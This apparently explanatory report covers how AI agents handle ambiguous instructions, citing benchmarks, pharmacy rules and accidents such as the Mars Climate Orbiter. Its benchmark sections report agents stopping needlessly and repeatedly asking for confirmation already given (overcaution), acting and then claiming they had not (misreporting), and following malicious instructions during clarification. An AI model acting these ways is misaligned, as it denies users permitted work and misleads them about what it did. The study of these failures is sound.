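Only about 16% of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. At those rates, roughly three in five of the clarifying questions the fully trained model asked were unnecessary. Asking that often could be worthwhile for medical orders but a nuisance for meeting dates.

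All these methods used fairly small or older models. Tang and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 43 planning tasks such as delivery routes and staff rosters. The agents had to find out facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline did not.

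Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the matched facts that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, but 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. On one group of larger problems, it asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts it needed. The models were much better at planning than at finding the facts they needed, since 5% to 28% of their plans failed when they had all the facts from the start.

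### How early to ask

A question loses value as the agent does more work that depends on the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps building a table for a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters and not calendar quarters. The study expresses this as a limit:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

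C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing information. To measure the effect, in more than 6,000 runs on 84 task versions, the researchers removed information from the task and supplied it at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had asked. For the set of tasks that showed the clearest effect, the table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

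| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An answer about the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through the task as at the start, but it had lost nearly all its value by the halfway point. These numbers are rough because they come from only 18 combinations of task and model for goals and 28 for inputs. Timing made no reliable difference on a set of office tasks that the agents usually failed anyway. On software repairs, even an answer that came 90% of the way through helped.

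When the models could choose for themselves, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%, which is late for anything that affects the goal. An agent should ask about a convention-dependent term before the first step that relies on it. The meaning of "quarter" affects every row of the table, so the agent should ask at once. A question about a delivery date that it needs only for the covering letter can wait, because the agent may later find a date such as 31/12, which shows that the day comes first.

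### Wording the question

"The usual units?" is a bad question because each side has its own idea of what is usual. A nurse in Manchester and a nurse in Boston would both answer "yes". That answer is equally likely under either convention, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent learns nothing. But the agent may now treat its reading as confirmed, which is worse than not having asked.

The two nurses would give different answers to "Is that 20 mmol/L or 20 mg/dL?" Adding what each reading would mean is even better: "Is that 20 mmol/L, which is very high, or 20 mg/dL, which is very low?" Someone who has never thought about units can still answer, because they know which problem the patient has. The agent may not have thought of the right meaning for a wristband or a private code, so a question about either should also allow "neither" as an answer.

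People tend to ask the most specific question they can, which saves the speaker effort. Mark Dingemanse and colleagues found this in a 2015 study of informal conversation in 12 languages, where listeners stopped to sort out a problem about once every 1.4 minutes. In every language, listeners used the same three types of question. They could signal trouble in general ("Huh?"), ask about one part ("Who?"), or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm ("You mean Anna?").

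A general question about a convention-dependent term is likely to fail even if the sender wants to help. Someone who says "one drop OD" and hears "Sorry?" will probably repeat the same words more clearly. Li and colleagues give an example from the *CIGAsk* tests, in which a user wanted a figure from a table that covered both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for more context, the user named the figure again, and the model gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, got the year, and answered correctly.

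An agent that is fairly sure of the meaning can also repeat the instruction in full words, as in "I'll cancel the booking for Monday 5 April 2027." Spelling out the month keeps anyone from mistaking it for a day, and the weekday gives the sender another chance to notice a mistake. But people may agree without reading closely. A question that names both possible dates makes them choose, so it is better when a mistake would do lasting damage.

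Hospitals and airlines check messages by having the listener repeat them, which they call read-back. In a 2004 study by Joan Barenfanger and colleagues, hospital laboratories asked the people they phoned with results to read them back. In 822 calls, this exposed 29 errors (3.5%), which the callers could correct on the spot. Most were failures to hear or write down the message correctly. Repetition is a good test for those, but it wouldn't reveal a difference in convention. If the laboratory says "glucose 20", the ward can repeat it correctly while assuming a different unit.

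Read-back also works only if the sender checks it. In February 1989, a controller cleared a cargo plane approaching Kuala Lumpur to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The crew mistook "two" for "to" and read back "four zero zero". The controller didn't correct them, and the plane hit a hillside, killing all four people on board. An agent's confirmation can fail in the same way if it is in the middle of a long status report, where the user may miss it.

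If the term will come up again, it is safer for the agent to ask about the case in hand and state the rule it will infer from the answer: "Is this 5 April or 4 May? I'll read your other dates the same way." The sender can then object to the rule, and also knows what the agent will assume next time. Asking "Do you write the day first?" would also cover future dates, but people may describe their habits wrongly or give the official policy instead.

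### Whom to ask

The best person to ask is the one with the lowest c + εL. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same comparison for agents that can hand a decision to an expert. The agent should hand it over when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of consulting them.

The person to ask about a convention-dependent term is usually whoever wrote the instruction. Other people can say what the term normally means where they work, but the writer may have meant something else. In the case of the yellow wristband, only the nurse who had put it on was sure to know what it meant. When L, the loss from a wrong interpretation, is large, asking the right person matters more than convenience. If L is 1,000, relying on a colleague at the next desk who is wrong 5% of the time carries an expected loss of 50, before counting the time it takes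 to ask.

If the agent can't reach the writer, the next best person to ask is someone in the writer's department, who probably shares the writer's convention. A colleague of the reader, or a second AI model, may only repeat the reader's default. When the instruction has passed through several hands, the agent should find the original version, because a secretary or another agent may already have expanded an abbreviation.

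Someone who knows what a term usually means may not have the authority to decide what it means in a particular instruction. A pharmacist may know what OD means in most British prescriptions, but only the prescriber can say how often this patient should take the drops. An agent must also check who is answering, because *ASPI* found that models were much more likely to follow malicious instructions while seeking clarification.

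## When should an agent hold or refuse an instruction?

Sometimes an agent has good reason to ask what an instruction means, but nobody is available to answer because the prescriber is performing surgery or the manager's office has closed. People often say the agent should then "refuse", which can mean three different things. The agent can hold the instruction while it keeps trying to get an answer, do only what is safe under every reading, or decline the instruction and leave the sender to issue a new one.

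An agent that holds an instruction can usually still act on part of it. Suppose a chart from another hospital gives a patient's glucose as "20" with no unit, and that hospital isn't answering the phone. The patient needs insulin under one interpretation and sugar under the other, so the agent should recommend neither yet. But both interpretations describe an emergency, so the agent can call a doctor, and a nurse can take about a minute to repeat the measurement on the ward's own meter, whose unit the staff know. Treatment depends on the patient's current glucose, and the charted figure may be hours old, so the new result is useful even though it won't show which unit the chart used.

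The chart entry is still ambiguous after the patient has been treated, so the agent should copy it into the new record as "20, unit not stated" rather than "20 mmol/L".

Refusing makes sense when the agent cannot hold an instruction, for example because it runs once a night and keeps no list of unfinished work. It also makes sense when any answer would come too late to be useful. The refusal has to reach somebody, since the sender will otherwise assume the agent is dealing with the task.

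*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a form of holding called informed abstention. The agent blocks only its next action and names what is missing. It then asks for the missing detail, runs one limited check, or hands the decision to a person. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why, then say what it will do once it knows. If it hands the decision over, it should explain what it tried and what the person needs to decide.

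### How pharmacists handle unclear orders

Pharmacists already have rules for ambiguous instructions. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Erroneous or Uncertain Prescriptions*, a pharmacist may not dispense a prescription that contains any significant uncertainty or ambiguity, and must contact the prescriber for the missing information. Another section, *Variation from Prescriptions*, forbids pharmacists to depart from a prescription without the prescriber's prior consent, except for permitted choices such as a generic version of the drug. So a pharmacist who can't tell whether the "OD" in "one drop OD" means once daily or the right eye may not pick the likelier reading or substitute a dose that seems sensible.

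The word "significant" leaves room for judgement. Pharmacists don't need to phone about every PRN, and the rule gives no probability at which a doubt becomes significant.

The same rule treats refusal separately. A pharmacist must not dispense a controlled drug, such as an opioid, knowing that the prescription has no legitimate medical purpose. This applies even if the prescription is clearly worded and the pharmacist has spoken to the prescriber. Agents could likewise hold unclear instructions and refuse those they shouldn't carry out under any reading.

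American hospitals also have to show that they follow up questions about orders. Under *A-0501* (2020), inspection guidance for hospitals in the Medicare programme, inspectors check whether the pharmacy routinely reviews orders before the first dose, and whether staff resolve questions with the prescriber and keep a written note of the discussion. Without a note, the next pharmacist might ring the prescriber again or, worse, assume that somebody already had. If staff can't reach the prescriber, another doctor responsible for the patient can write a new order, so the treatment can be decided without finding out what the first doctor meant.

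About 93% of the abbreviation errors in the MEDMARX reports never reached a patient. This gives a rough idea of how many errors pharmacists, nurses and others catch, though the reports leave out errors that nobody noticed.

While a pharmacist waits for the prescriber to clarify a prescription, the patient goes without the drug. The delay matters little for most eye drops but a great deal for a drug that stops a seizure. The California rule on unclear prescriptions makes no exception for urgent drugs. It works because most prescriptions can wait an hour, and hospitals keep emergency drugs on the wards for cases that can't. Anyone applying the same rule to an agent should first check that its tasks can wait.

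### The conditions for holding

An agent should hold an instruction when the plausible readings call for incompatible actions, the wrong action would do serious or permanent harm, and nobody with authority can answer before the action is due. If any of these conditions is missing, the agent has a better option than holding.

| Missing condition | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
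| The readings call for different actions | "Cancel the booking for 04/04/2027" | Cancel it, since both readings give 4 April |
| The wrong action does serious or permanent harm | "Draft an agenda for the meeting on 05/04/2027" | Use the likelier date and state it |
| Nobody can answer in time | "Pay the supplier on 05/04/2027", from a manager who is online | Ask, and wait for the reply |

Whether someone can answer "in time" depends on when waiting starts to do harm. Suppose a manager writes "Cancel the hotel for 05/04/2027" and then goes on holiday. The firm has bookings for both 5 April and 4 May. Cancelling the April room is free until 30 March, and the firm loses £200 if it keeps a room it doesn't need. If the agent cancels the April room by mistake, replacing it costs an extra £600.

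The agent can hold the instruction at no cost until the evening of 30 March, when it has to choose. It should cancel the room if it is more than 75% sure that the manager meant 5 April. At 80%, for example, cancelling has an expected loss of £120 (0.2 × £600) and keeping the room has one of £160 (0.8 × £200). At 70%, the losses are £180 and £140, so it should keep the room.

A hold therefore needs a deadline and a plan for what the agent will do if the manager hasn't replied by then. The agent should tell the manager both straight away: "If I don't hear from you by 6 pm on 30 March, I'll cancel 5 April and keep 4 May."

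### The cost of doing nothing

Holding an instruction can also do harm. If a patient's heart has stopped and the staff don't know what the wristband means, waiting has the same effect as reading it as "do not resuscitate". It is usually safer to start resuscitation while somebody checks the chart, even though this involves doing more, because the team can stop later but can't recover lost minutes. However, the team may be overriding the patient's wishes until the answer comes.

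The answer to the objection is to give waiting its own expected loss and compare it with the others. If D(m, t) is the harm done by waiting for a time t when m is the correct reading, then:

expected loss of waiting = Σ_m P(m) × D(m, t)

This assumes that the wait produces a reliable answer. If it doesn't, the agent must add the loss it still expects afterwards.

In the glucose example, giving insulin to a patient with low glucose caused a loss of 1,000, and giving sugar to a patient with high glucose caused a loss of 10. Suppose also that each minute without treatment adds a loss of 15 if the patient's glucose is low, but only 0.05 if it is high, because doctors bring high glucose down over hours. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. The table gives the expected loss of each option.

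| What the agent knows | Insulin now | Sugar now | Wait 1 minute for a meter | Wait 30 minutes for a call | Wait 60 minutes for a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only (98.9% sure the glucose is high) | 11 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| Patient is sweating and confused (75% sure) | 250 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 114 | 227 |

If a nurse has only the chart to go on, waiting is better than either treatment for about 46 minutes. If the patient is sweating and confused, giving sugar becomes better than waiting after only two minutes. The nurse should test first if a meter is at hand, but give sugar first if the meter has to be fetched from another floor. A general rule to do nothing when in doubt would therefore endanger the sweating, confused patient almost immediately.

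An agent could also justify acting instead of waiting by treating everything as urgent. It is therefore safer for the operator to set the loss assigned to delay for each type of action, as with the other losses.

### How well agents judge when to stop

An agent that always stops would do well on a test made up only of unclear instructions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for a single change that means the agent should stop and either refuse or ask. Agents get credit for a pair only if they handle both tasks correctly, so those that always act or always refuse score zero.

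The pairs cover eight kinds of problem, two of which involve unclear instructions. One is a missing detail, as in a request to send "the patient's record" without naming the patient. The other is an ambiguous action, as in "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. The table shows six of the 17 models, and its first two columns of results cover all eight kinds of problem.

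| Model | Acted correctly when it should | Stopped correctly when it should | Both versions right: missing detail | Both versions right: ambiguous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 69.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 82.5% | 61.8% | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 34.2% | 28.1% |
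| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 43.8% | 19.2% |

The 17 models averaged 51% of pairs for missing details and 39% for ambiguous actions. Each kind of problem has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between the averages fits the idea that an ambiguous word is harder to notice than a missing detail.

Most of the errors were failures to stop. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the cases where they should have acted and stopped correctly in 59% of those where they should have stopped. The remaining cases where they should have acted include failed attempts as well as needless stops. Opus 4.7 stopped needlessly in 19% of the tasks it should have done, and Gemini 3 Flash in 5%.

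More capable models aren't necessarily better at stopping when they should. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, correct actions rose from 77% to 87%, while correct stops fell from 68% to 61%. Newer models are now available, but greater skill at tasks is not enough reason to expect them to stop correctly.

The stakes also made little difference to how often the models stopped correctly. They did so in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of the tasks that only called for a report.

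How an agent fails when it should stop also matters. In 19.7% of the runs where it should have stopped, the agent went ahead and didn't mention a problem. In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but never told the user that it had stopped, which leaves the user waiting for work that has stopped. In another 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

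Some good results were luck. Liu and colleagues examined five cases with unclear instructions, including verbs such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or sending it. No model pointed out the ambiguity in any of them. Opus 4.7 made the safer choice and saved the document, but an agent that doesn't notice the other reading may well send the next one.

This test, like the tests of clarifying questions, applies only partly to convention-dependent terms, because its unclear instructions look vague and a date like "05/04/2027" doesn't. It also scores a refusal and a clarifying question as equally correct, so it doesn't show whether agents choose well between holding and refusing.

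### Adding a check before the action

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful, but the effect depends on how careful the agent already was. When Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to verify every request and never guess, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 40% of pairs correct to 63%. Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 51% because it stopped needlessly in 41% of the tasks it should have done.

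Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found a more extreme version of this in 144 simulated tasks in personnel and server management. When told to pause before risky actions, GPT-4o stopped in 83% of the hazardous cases, up from 53%, but completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. They then moved this safeguard into software that runs before each action and checks that every required field has a value and that the agent has verified the current state of the system. A separate model judges whether the user approved the action. With these checks, GPT-4o stopped in 90% of the hazardous cases and completed 22 of the safe tasks.

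A check for missing fields or unclear requests would probably miss an ambiguous date. In "Cancel the booking for 05/04/2027", the date field is filled in and the user has clearly asked for a cancellation. To catch the ambiguity, the software would have to test whether the same words could also call for a different action.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, a system with such a test. Before an agent changes anything, ProvenanceGuard checks that the tool suits the task and that values such as names and amounts come from the user's request or the results of earlier steps. Cancelling 5 April would pass both checks, since 5 April is one way to read the date. A language model then lists the actions that the request would support, without being shown the agent's choice. If there is more than one, the system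 blocks the action so that the agent can ask the user. Looking things up is exempt, so the agent can keep searching for evidence during a hold.

She and her colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 models on recorded agent runs, many of which involved requests with missing information. In some runs, the agent had done something the user hadn't clearly asked for. ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of these, while a model simply asked to judge each action missed 44.3%. ProvenanceGuard needlessly interrupted 14.5% of the runs that were fine, compared with 10.9% for the simple judge, but there were only 34 such runs, too few to tell whether the difference is real.

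The improvement was smaller on a second set of runs, where unclear requests were less common. ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7% of the bad runs, compared with 32.4% for the simple judge, and interrupted 13.0% of the successful ones, compared with 31.2%. Neither set was designed to test local conventions. The last check should work for dates and common units, but not for private codes that the model has never encountered.

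## How can an instruction carry its convention with it?

An agent has less to infer, ask about or hold when an instruction states its own convention. Engineers, airlines, police forces and hospitals have tried to get people to write that way, usually after an accident or a near miss. Writing a convention down changed little unless somebody checked that people followed it.

### Units that nobody checked

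In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a program on the ground reported the push from the spacecraft's thrusters in the wrong unit. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification for the program's output required newton-seconds, but the program produced pound-force seconds. The navigators assumed that the figures followed the specification, so they underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45, the number of newtons in one pound of force.

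Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. They had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 km above Mars, but it came within about 57 km. It could not survive below 80 km.

The specification stated the correct unit all along, but neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly, as NASA (2009) explained in a later safety message. The investigators also found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test, which would have run the program's output through the navigation software to check whether the results made sense.

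Engineers found other mistakes in the same files. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because of formatting errors and wrong data about the craft's orientation. Those errors stopped the work, so somebody had to fix them. But the software accepted the values in the wrong unit because they were still numbers.

In April 1999, within a week of starting to use the corrected files, the navigators could see that something was wrong with the thruster figures. They discussed the problem by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for anomalies, and nobody resolved it. The orbiter also calculated its own changes in speed in the correct unit and sent them to Earth. NASA's investigators thought that comparing the two sets of figures early might have exposed the error, but the navigators didn't know about the orbiter's figures until long after launch.

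Air Canada had a similar failure in July 1983, when Flight 143 ran out of fuel and glided to an emergency landing at Gimli, Manitoba. The Boeing 767's fuel gauges were blank, so the crew and mechanics in Montreal measured the fuel's depth with sticks, converted it to litres and then calculated the weight. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) reconstructs the arithmetic. The flight needed at least 22,300 kg of fuel.

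| Step | Calculation in Montreal | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already in the tanks | 3,924 + 3,758 = 7,682 litres | 7,682 litres |
| Its weight | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597, taken as kilograms | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Weight to add | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Volume to add | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = about 4,917 litres | 16,120 × 2.2 ÷ 1.77 = 20,036 litres |

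The factor 1.77 is the weight of a litre of fuel in pounds. The fueller rounded the volume up to 5,000 litres, and the plane left Montreal with about 10,200 kg of fuel, less than half of what it needed.

The fuelling companies supplied the same factor for every Air Canada plane. It was right for all of them except the new 767, the only type in the fleet that measured fuel in kilograms. One fueller in Ottawa told the inquiry that he hadn't known about the difference.

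Air Canada's fuel slip also mislabelled the factor as "specific gravity", which is a liquid's density divided by that of water. Specific gravity has no unit and is about 0.8 for jet fuel. The airline's manual, which the crew didn't consult, gave it as 0.80, along with a formula that included the missing division by 2.2. Lockwood thought the crew would undoubtedly have noticed the shortage if the fuellers had given them the true specific gravity.

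The captain checked the calculation with a calculator and correctly found no mistake in the arithmetic. In Ottawa, staff measured the fuel again, used a factor of 1.78 and got the figure the crew expected. Neither check could reveal the error, because both used pounds per litre.

Air Canada then changed its procedures, as the Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety* describes. New charts convert the depth in centimetres directly to kilograms, so nobody has to choose a factor. The flight crew and the mechanics separately measure the fuel and calculate its weight, then compare results. The airline also renamed the factor "Fuel Weight Conversion Factor". The new name isn't false, but it still doesn't show whether the weight is in pounds or kilograms.

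The charts are probably the most useful change because they remove the step that went wrong. Having a second person check the calculation doesn't catch the error if both people multiply by 1.77. Accidents like this are too rare for anyone to measure how much the changes helped.

### Plain words and standard colours

American police forces developed "ten-codes" to keep radio messages short and private, and each force could give the codes its own meanings. FEMA (2016), the federal emergency agency, gives the example of 10-88, which means "present phone number" in one agency and "officer needs help" in another. If an officer used it to call for help on a shared channel, listeners from another agency might think the officer was asking for a phone number.

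The remedy was to drop the codes when agencies work together. Starting in fiscal year 2006, FEMA required plain language in multi-agency incidents as a condition of federal preparedness grants. Some local teams resisted, and Government Executive's *Local emergency teams resist plain-language radio rules* (2005) reported an official warning that they would lose money if they kept resisting.

FEMA let police keep ten-codes for everyday work and repeated the rule for joint operations in a later alert. The exception respects local habits, but an officer who says "10-40" all year then has to remember to say "bank robbery" during a disaster, when there is little time to think. FEMA hoped that people would eventually use plain language every day.

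Government Technology probably overstated the role of differing codes when it blamed them for most of the communication failures in the Columbine shooting, the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. Agencies whose radios don't work together can't exchange plain words either. The grant rule gave agencies a reason to change how they spoke, but their compliance doesn't show that they misunderstood one another less.

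Hospitals kept their wristband colours and tried to agree on what the colours meant. After the near miss with the yellow band, a task force in Pennsylvania drew up a common scheme. In *Letters to the Editor*, Sacks (2006), the director of patient safety at a Philadelphia hospital, objected that a state standard covered too small an area. Many doctors there also worked in New Jersey or Delaware, some only 15 minutes away. Hospitals that adopted the scheme might also have to change again if a different national standard followed. A rival scheme from an alliance of six western states used a different colour for "do not resuscitate".

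The changeover itself caused errors. In 2009, the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory received reports of staff applying outdated bands that their hospital had not thrown away when it adopted the new scheme. An old band could be more misleading after the change than before, because a nurse who has just learned the new colours has good reason to trust them. Hospitals therefore need to remove the old stock on the day the new colours take effect.

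One hospital adopting the scheme planned to use wide bands with the reason stamped on them, such as "allergy". Staff can still understand a leftover band if the reason is printed on it. The hospital also asked whether it should make patients remove charity wristbands, such as the yellow Lance Armstrong ones. The state had received no reports of confusion with them in five years but thought removing them might help in an emergency.

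The wristband reports show that errors continued after standardisation, but not whether they became less common, because nobody counted the bands that staff read correctly.

### Banning abbreviations and prompting writers

The Joint Commission's "Do Not Use" list has applied to American hospitals since 2004, but in the commission's own surveys, hospital compliance fell from 75.2% that year to 64.2% in 2006. The surveyors may have become stricter, or staff may have gone back to using the banned abbreviations. Staff have an incentive to use them, since the writer saves a few seconds and somebody else has to work out the meaning.

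Stronger enforcement seems to help. Toomath and Hibbert cite a Saudi study in which extensive training followed by a hospital-wide ban cut the use of abbreviations by 65%. They also describe a trial with 59 trainee doctors, some of whom couldn't save or print an electronic note until they had spelled out every banned abbreviation. Those doctors also had the largest drop in banned abbreviations in their handwritten notes, which no software checked.

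Toomath and Hibbert tried something milder at their Sydney hospital in 2019. They had the hospital email all 126 of its junior doctors twice about the risk that abbreviations in discharge letters pose to patients. The email explained how to add 11 abbreviations to a personal dictionary in the records software. Once these were added, a doctor who typed "HTN" would see "hypertension" and could accept it by pressing Enter or ignore it by typing on. The researchers counted abbreviations in 200 letters from before the emails and 200 from ten weeks after the first email. The middle row of the table is calculated from their totals.

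| Abbreviations | Uses before | Uses after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 with prompts | 259 | 146 | −44% |
| All others | 1,409 | 947 | −33% |
| Total | 1,668 | 1,093 | −34% |

Use of abbreviations without a prompt also fell by a third, so the prompts can't explain most of the reduction. Toomath and Hibbert attribute most of it to the warning in the email. Results varied by abbreviation, with "FU" (follow-up) falling from 21 uses to 4 and "PMHx" (past medical history) rising from 30 to 39.

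The study had no control group, and the researchers don't know how many doctors set up the prompts. The first letters came from early in the doctors' working year and the second from about nine months later, so experience might account for some of the change. But an earlier audit at the same hospital, done late in the working year, found about as many abbreviations per letter as the first count, which makes experience a less likely explanation. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted, or whether the GPs who received the letters understood them better.

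Prompting the writer still has an advantage over expanding abbreviations later, because the writer knows what "CP" means in this letter and can reject a wrong expansion. Software that processes old records has to guess. Toomath and Hibbert note that such software has reduced abbreviations but introduced errors.

### Stating the unit and format in the data

Much of what an agent receives comes from forms and databases, whose designers can require entries to follow a stated convention. ISO 8601, an international standard for dates, puts the year first, then the month and the day. UCUM, a standard set of codes for units, has separate codes for the American and British gallons. Free text can also state its convention.

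| Instruction | Version that states its convention |
|---|---|
| "Cancel the booking for 03/04/2027" | "Cancel the booking for 2027-04-03" |
| "Add 50 gallons" | "Add 50 imperial gallons" |
| "Glucose 20" | "Glucose 20 mmol/L" |
| "Order PT for bed 4" | "Order a prothrombin time test for bed 4" |

These formats help only if somebody who knows the meaning fills them in. A manager who picks 3 April from a calendar produces a reliable "2027-04-03". If an agent converts "03/04/2027" to the same format, the result looks just as reliable but may be a guess. The record should therefore keep the original text and show who converted it. It should also allow "unit not stated" as an entry, because people and programs that are required to enter a unit will enter one even when they don't know which is correct.

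Software can check that a unit field contains an approved code, but not that the number next to it is in that unit. The orbiter's program could have written "newton-seconds" beside the same wrong figures. An end-to-end test can catch such a mismatch. For example, before a hospital lets an agent use another hospital's results, it could ask that hospital to send a record for an invented patient with a glucose of 5.5 mmol/L. The agent should receive either 5.5 mmol/L or 99 mg/dL.

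### Giving the agent a glossary

International standards cover units and dates but not a firm's private terms, so the firm can define those for its agent in a glossary or an ontology. An ontology is a structured glossary that also records how terms relate to one another and often where the data for each one is stored.

In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) measured the effect on 50 tasks from five industries, two of them Vietnamese. They ran three models 600 times each, providing no reference material, about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of plain text, a longer structured ontology, or the ontology plus a final quality check. The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for their main model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the quality check. An insurer's combined ratio is its claims and expenses as a share of its premiums, and persistency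 is the share of policies that customers keep.

| Tasks | No glossary | Plain text | Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five industries | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| One task on the combined ratio | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| One task on persistency | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The ontology raised scores by 0.28 to 0.29 in the Vietnamese industries and by an average of 0.12 in the other three. This fits the idea that a glossary helps most with terms rare in a model's training text. But the ontology did no better than plain text overall, and it lowered the score on some well-known terms. So a firm can reasonably start by explaining its vocabulary to its agent in a few clear paragraphs.

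The size of these gains is uncertain because the correct answers came from the same material as the glossary, and a language model marked the agents' answers. The test therefore mainly shows that agents adopt the definitions they receive, which is what a firm with its own conventions needs them to do.

Tuan and Sanyal suggest that a glossary leave out terms the model can already define. This saves space, but it could be a mistake for terms whose meaning depends on local convention. A model can define "turnover" as sales revenue, but a personnel department uses the word for the rate at which employees leave, so its glossary should include it. The better test for including a term is whether the firm's meaning differs from the model's default reading.

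*UniDataAgent* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an ontology at China Unicom, a telecoms company, on 40 real business questions. The agent with the ontology answered 95.0% correctly, compared with 72.5% for one that searched the company's documents and worked out the definitions itself. However, only 22 of the questions mainly tested whether the agent had chosen the right measure, period or category. On those, the scores were 90.9% and 81.8%, a difference of two questions. Most of the improvement came from questions that required a complete comparison of regions or a combination of several measures.

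Building the ontology took a few hours with a language model's help, compared with about a week by hand. The system tests each new version on typical business questions, and Duan and colleagues recommend that experts approve any change that is uncertain or important.

### When two organisations fill in the same form

A firm's glossary doesn't bind its suppliers. Suppose a buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent an order with the deadline "2027-04-05". The buyer means that the goods must arrive by then, but the supplier takes it to mean that they must leave the warehouse by then. Both agents use the same form, and the date is in ISO format. If the goods ship on 5 April and delivery takes three days, they arrive on 8 April, and each agent can show that it used the field correctly.

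This is the semantic divergence that Reid and colleagues describe. Among other controls, they recommend a shared schema, which fixes the fields and their format but can't prevent this kind of error. They also want the contract between the organisations to define terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment", and to settle whose interpretation prevails in a dispute. This matters more between organisations than within one, because neither side can reverse a completed transaction alone.

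In this example, the simplest fix is to replace "deadline" with "arrive by" or "dispatch by" and state the time zone. But the designers must first know that the two firms use the word differently. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend joint tests, in which the organisations run their agents together in a simulated environment. The two firms could give both agents an order that leaves on 5 April and arrives on 8 April, then ask each whether the order is late. If the agents disagree, the firms have found the problem before it affects a real order.

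In longer chains of agents, an instruction needs to carry its original wording as well. Abbaschian imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more serious reading. The ministry's own assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister takes that assistant's confident summary as a sign of urgency. Nobody later in the chain has a chance to notice that the first assistant guessed. If each agent passed on the original request with its interpretation, the minister could at least see that the request was ambiguous.

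### Local needs and outdated definitions

Standardising causes problems, often for people who already had a system that worked. American City & County's *All together now* reports that several police agencies had given ten-codes their own meanings to suit specific needs. On the same page as Sacks's letter, an infection control director at another Pennsylvania hospital explained that staff there used green bands for patients in isolation, and that this worked very well. The editors answered that the scheme should reserve a few main colours for a minimum set of meanings, and that hospitals could use other colours or patterns for anything else.

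Organisations that share agents could use the same compromise. A London office can keep writing the day first in its own notes, as long as it spells out the month or uses ISO 8601 in every date it sends to New York.

This works less well when the same people use both conventions, as Air Canada's staff did. Converting the 767s back to imperial units would have cost US$65,000 per plane, or about $780,000 for the airline's twelve. Converting the rest of the fleet to metric would have taken about two years. A manager warned that mechanics might meanwhile work on a metric plane in the morning and an imperial one of the same type in the afternoon. Lockwood doubted that faster conversions in Europe had caused more accidents, and recommended that Air Canada go fully metric as quickly as possible.

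Somebody has to keep an organisation's standard up to date. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Recommendations for terminology, abbreviations and symbols used in medicines documentation* date from 2016. A review that began in 2023 proposed separating the advice for paper and digital records, and adding guidance on assessing the risk when a hospital departs from the list. A firm's vocabulary may change faster. If 5% of its terms change meaning each year and nobody updates the glossary, about 14% of the entries will be wrong after three years.

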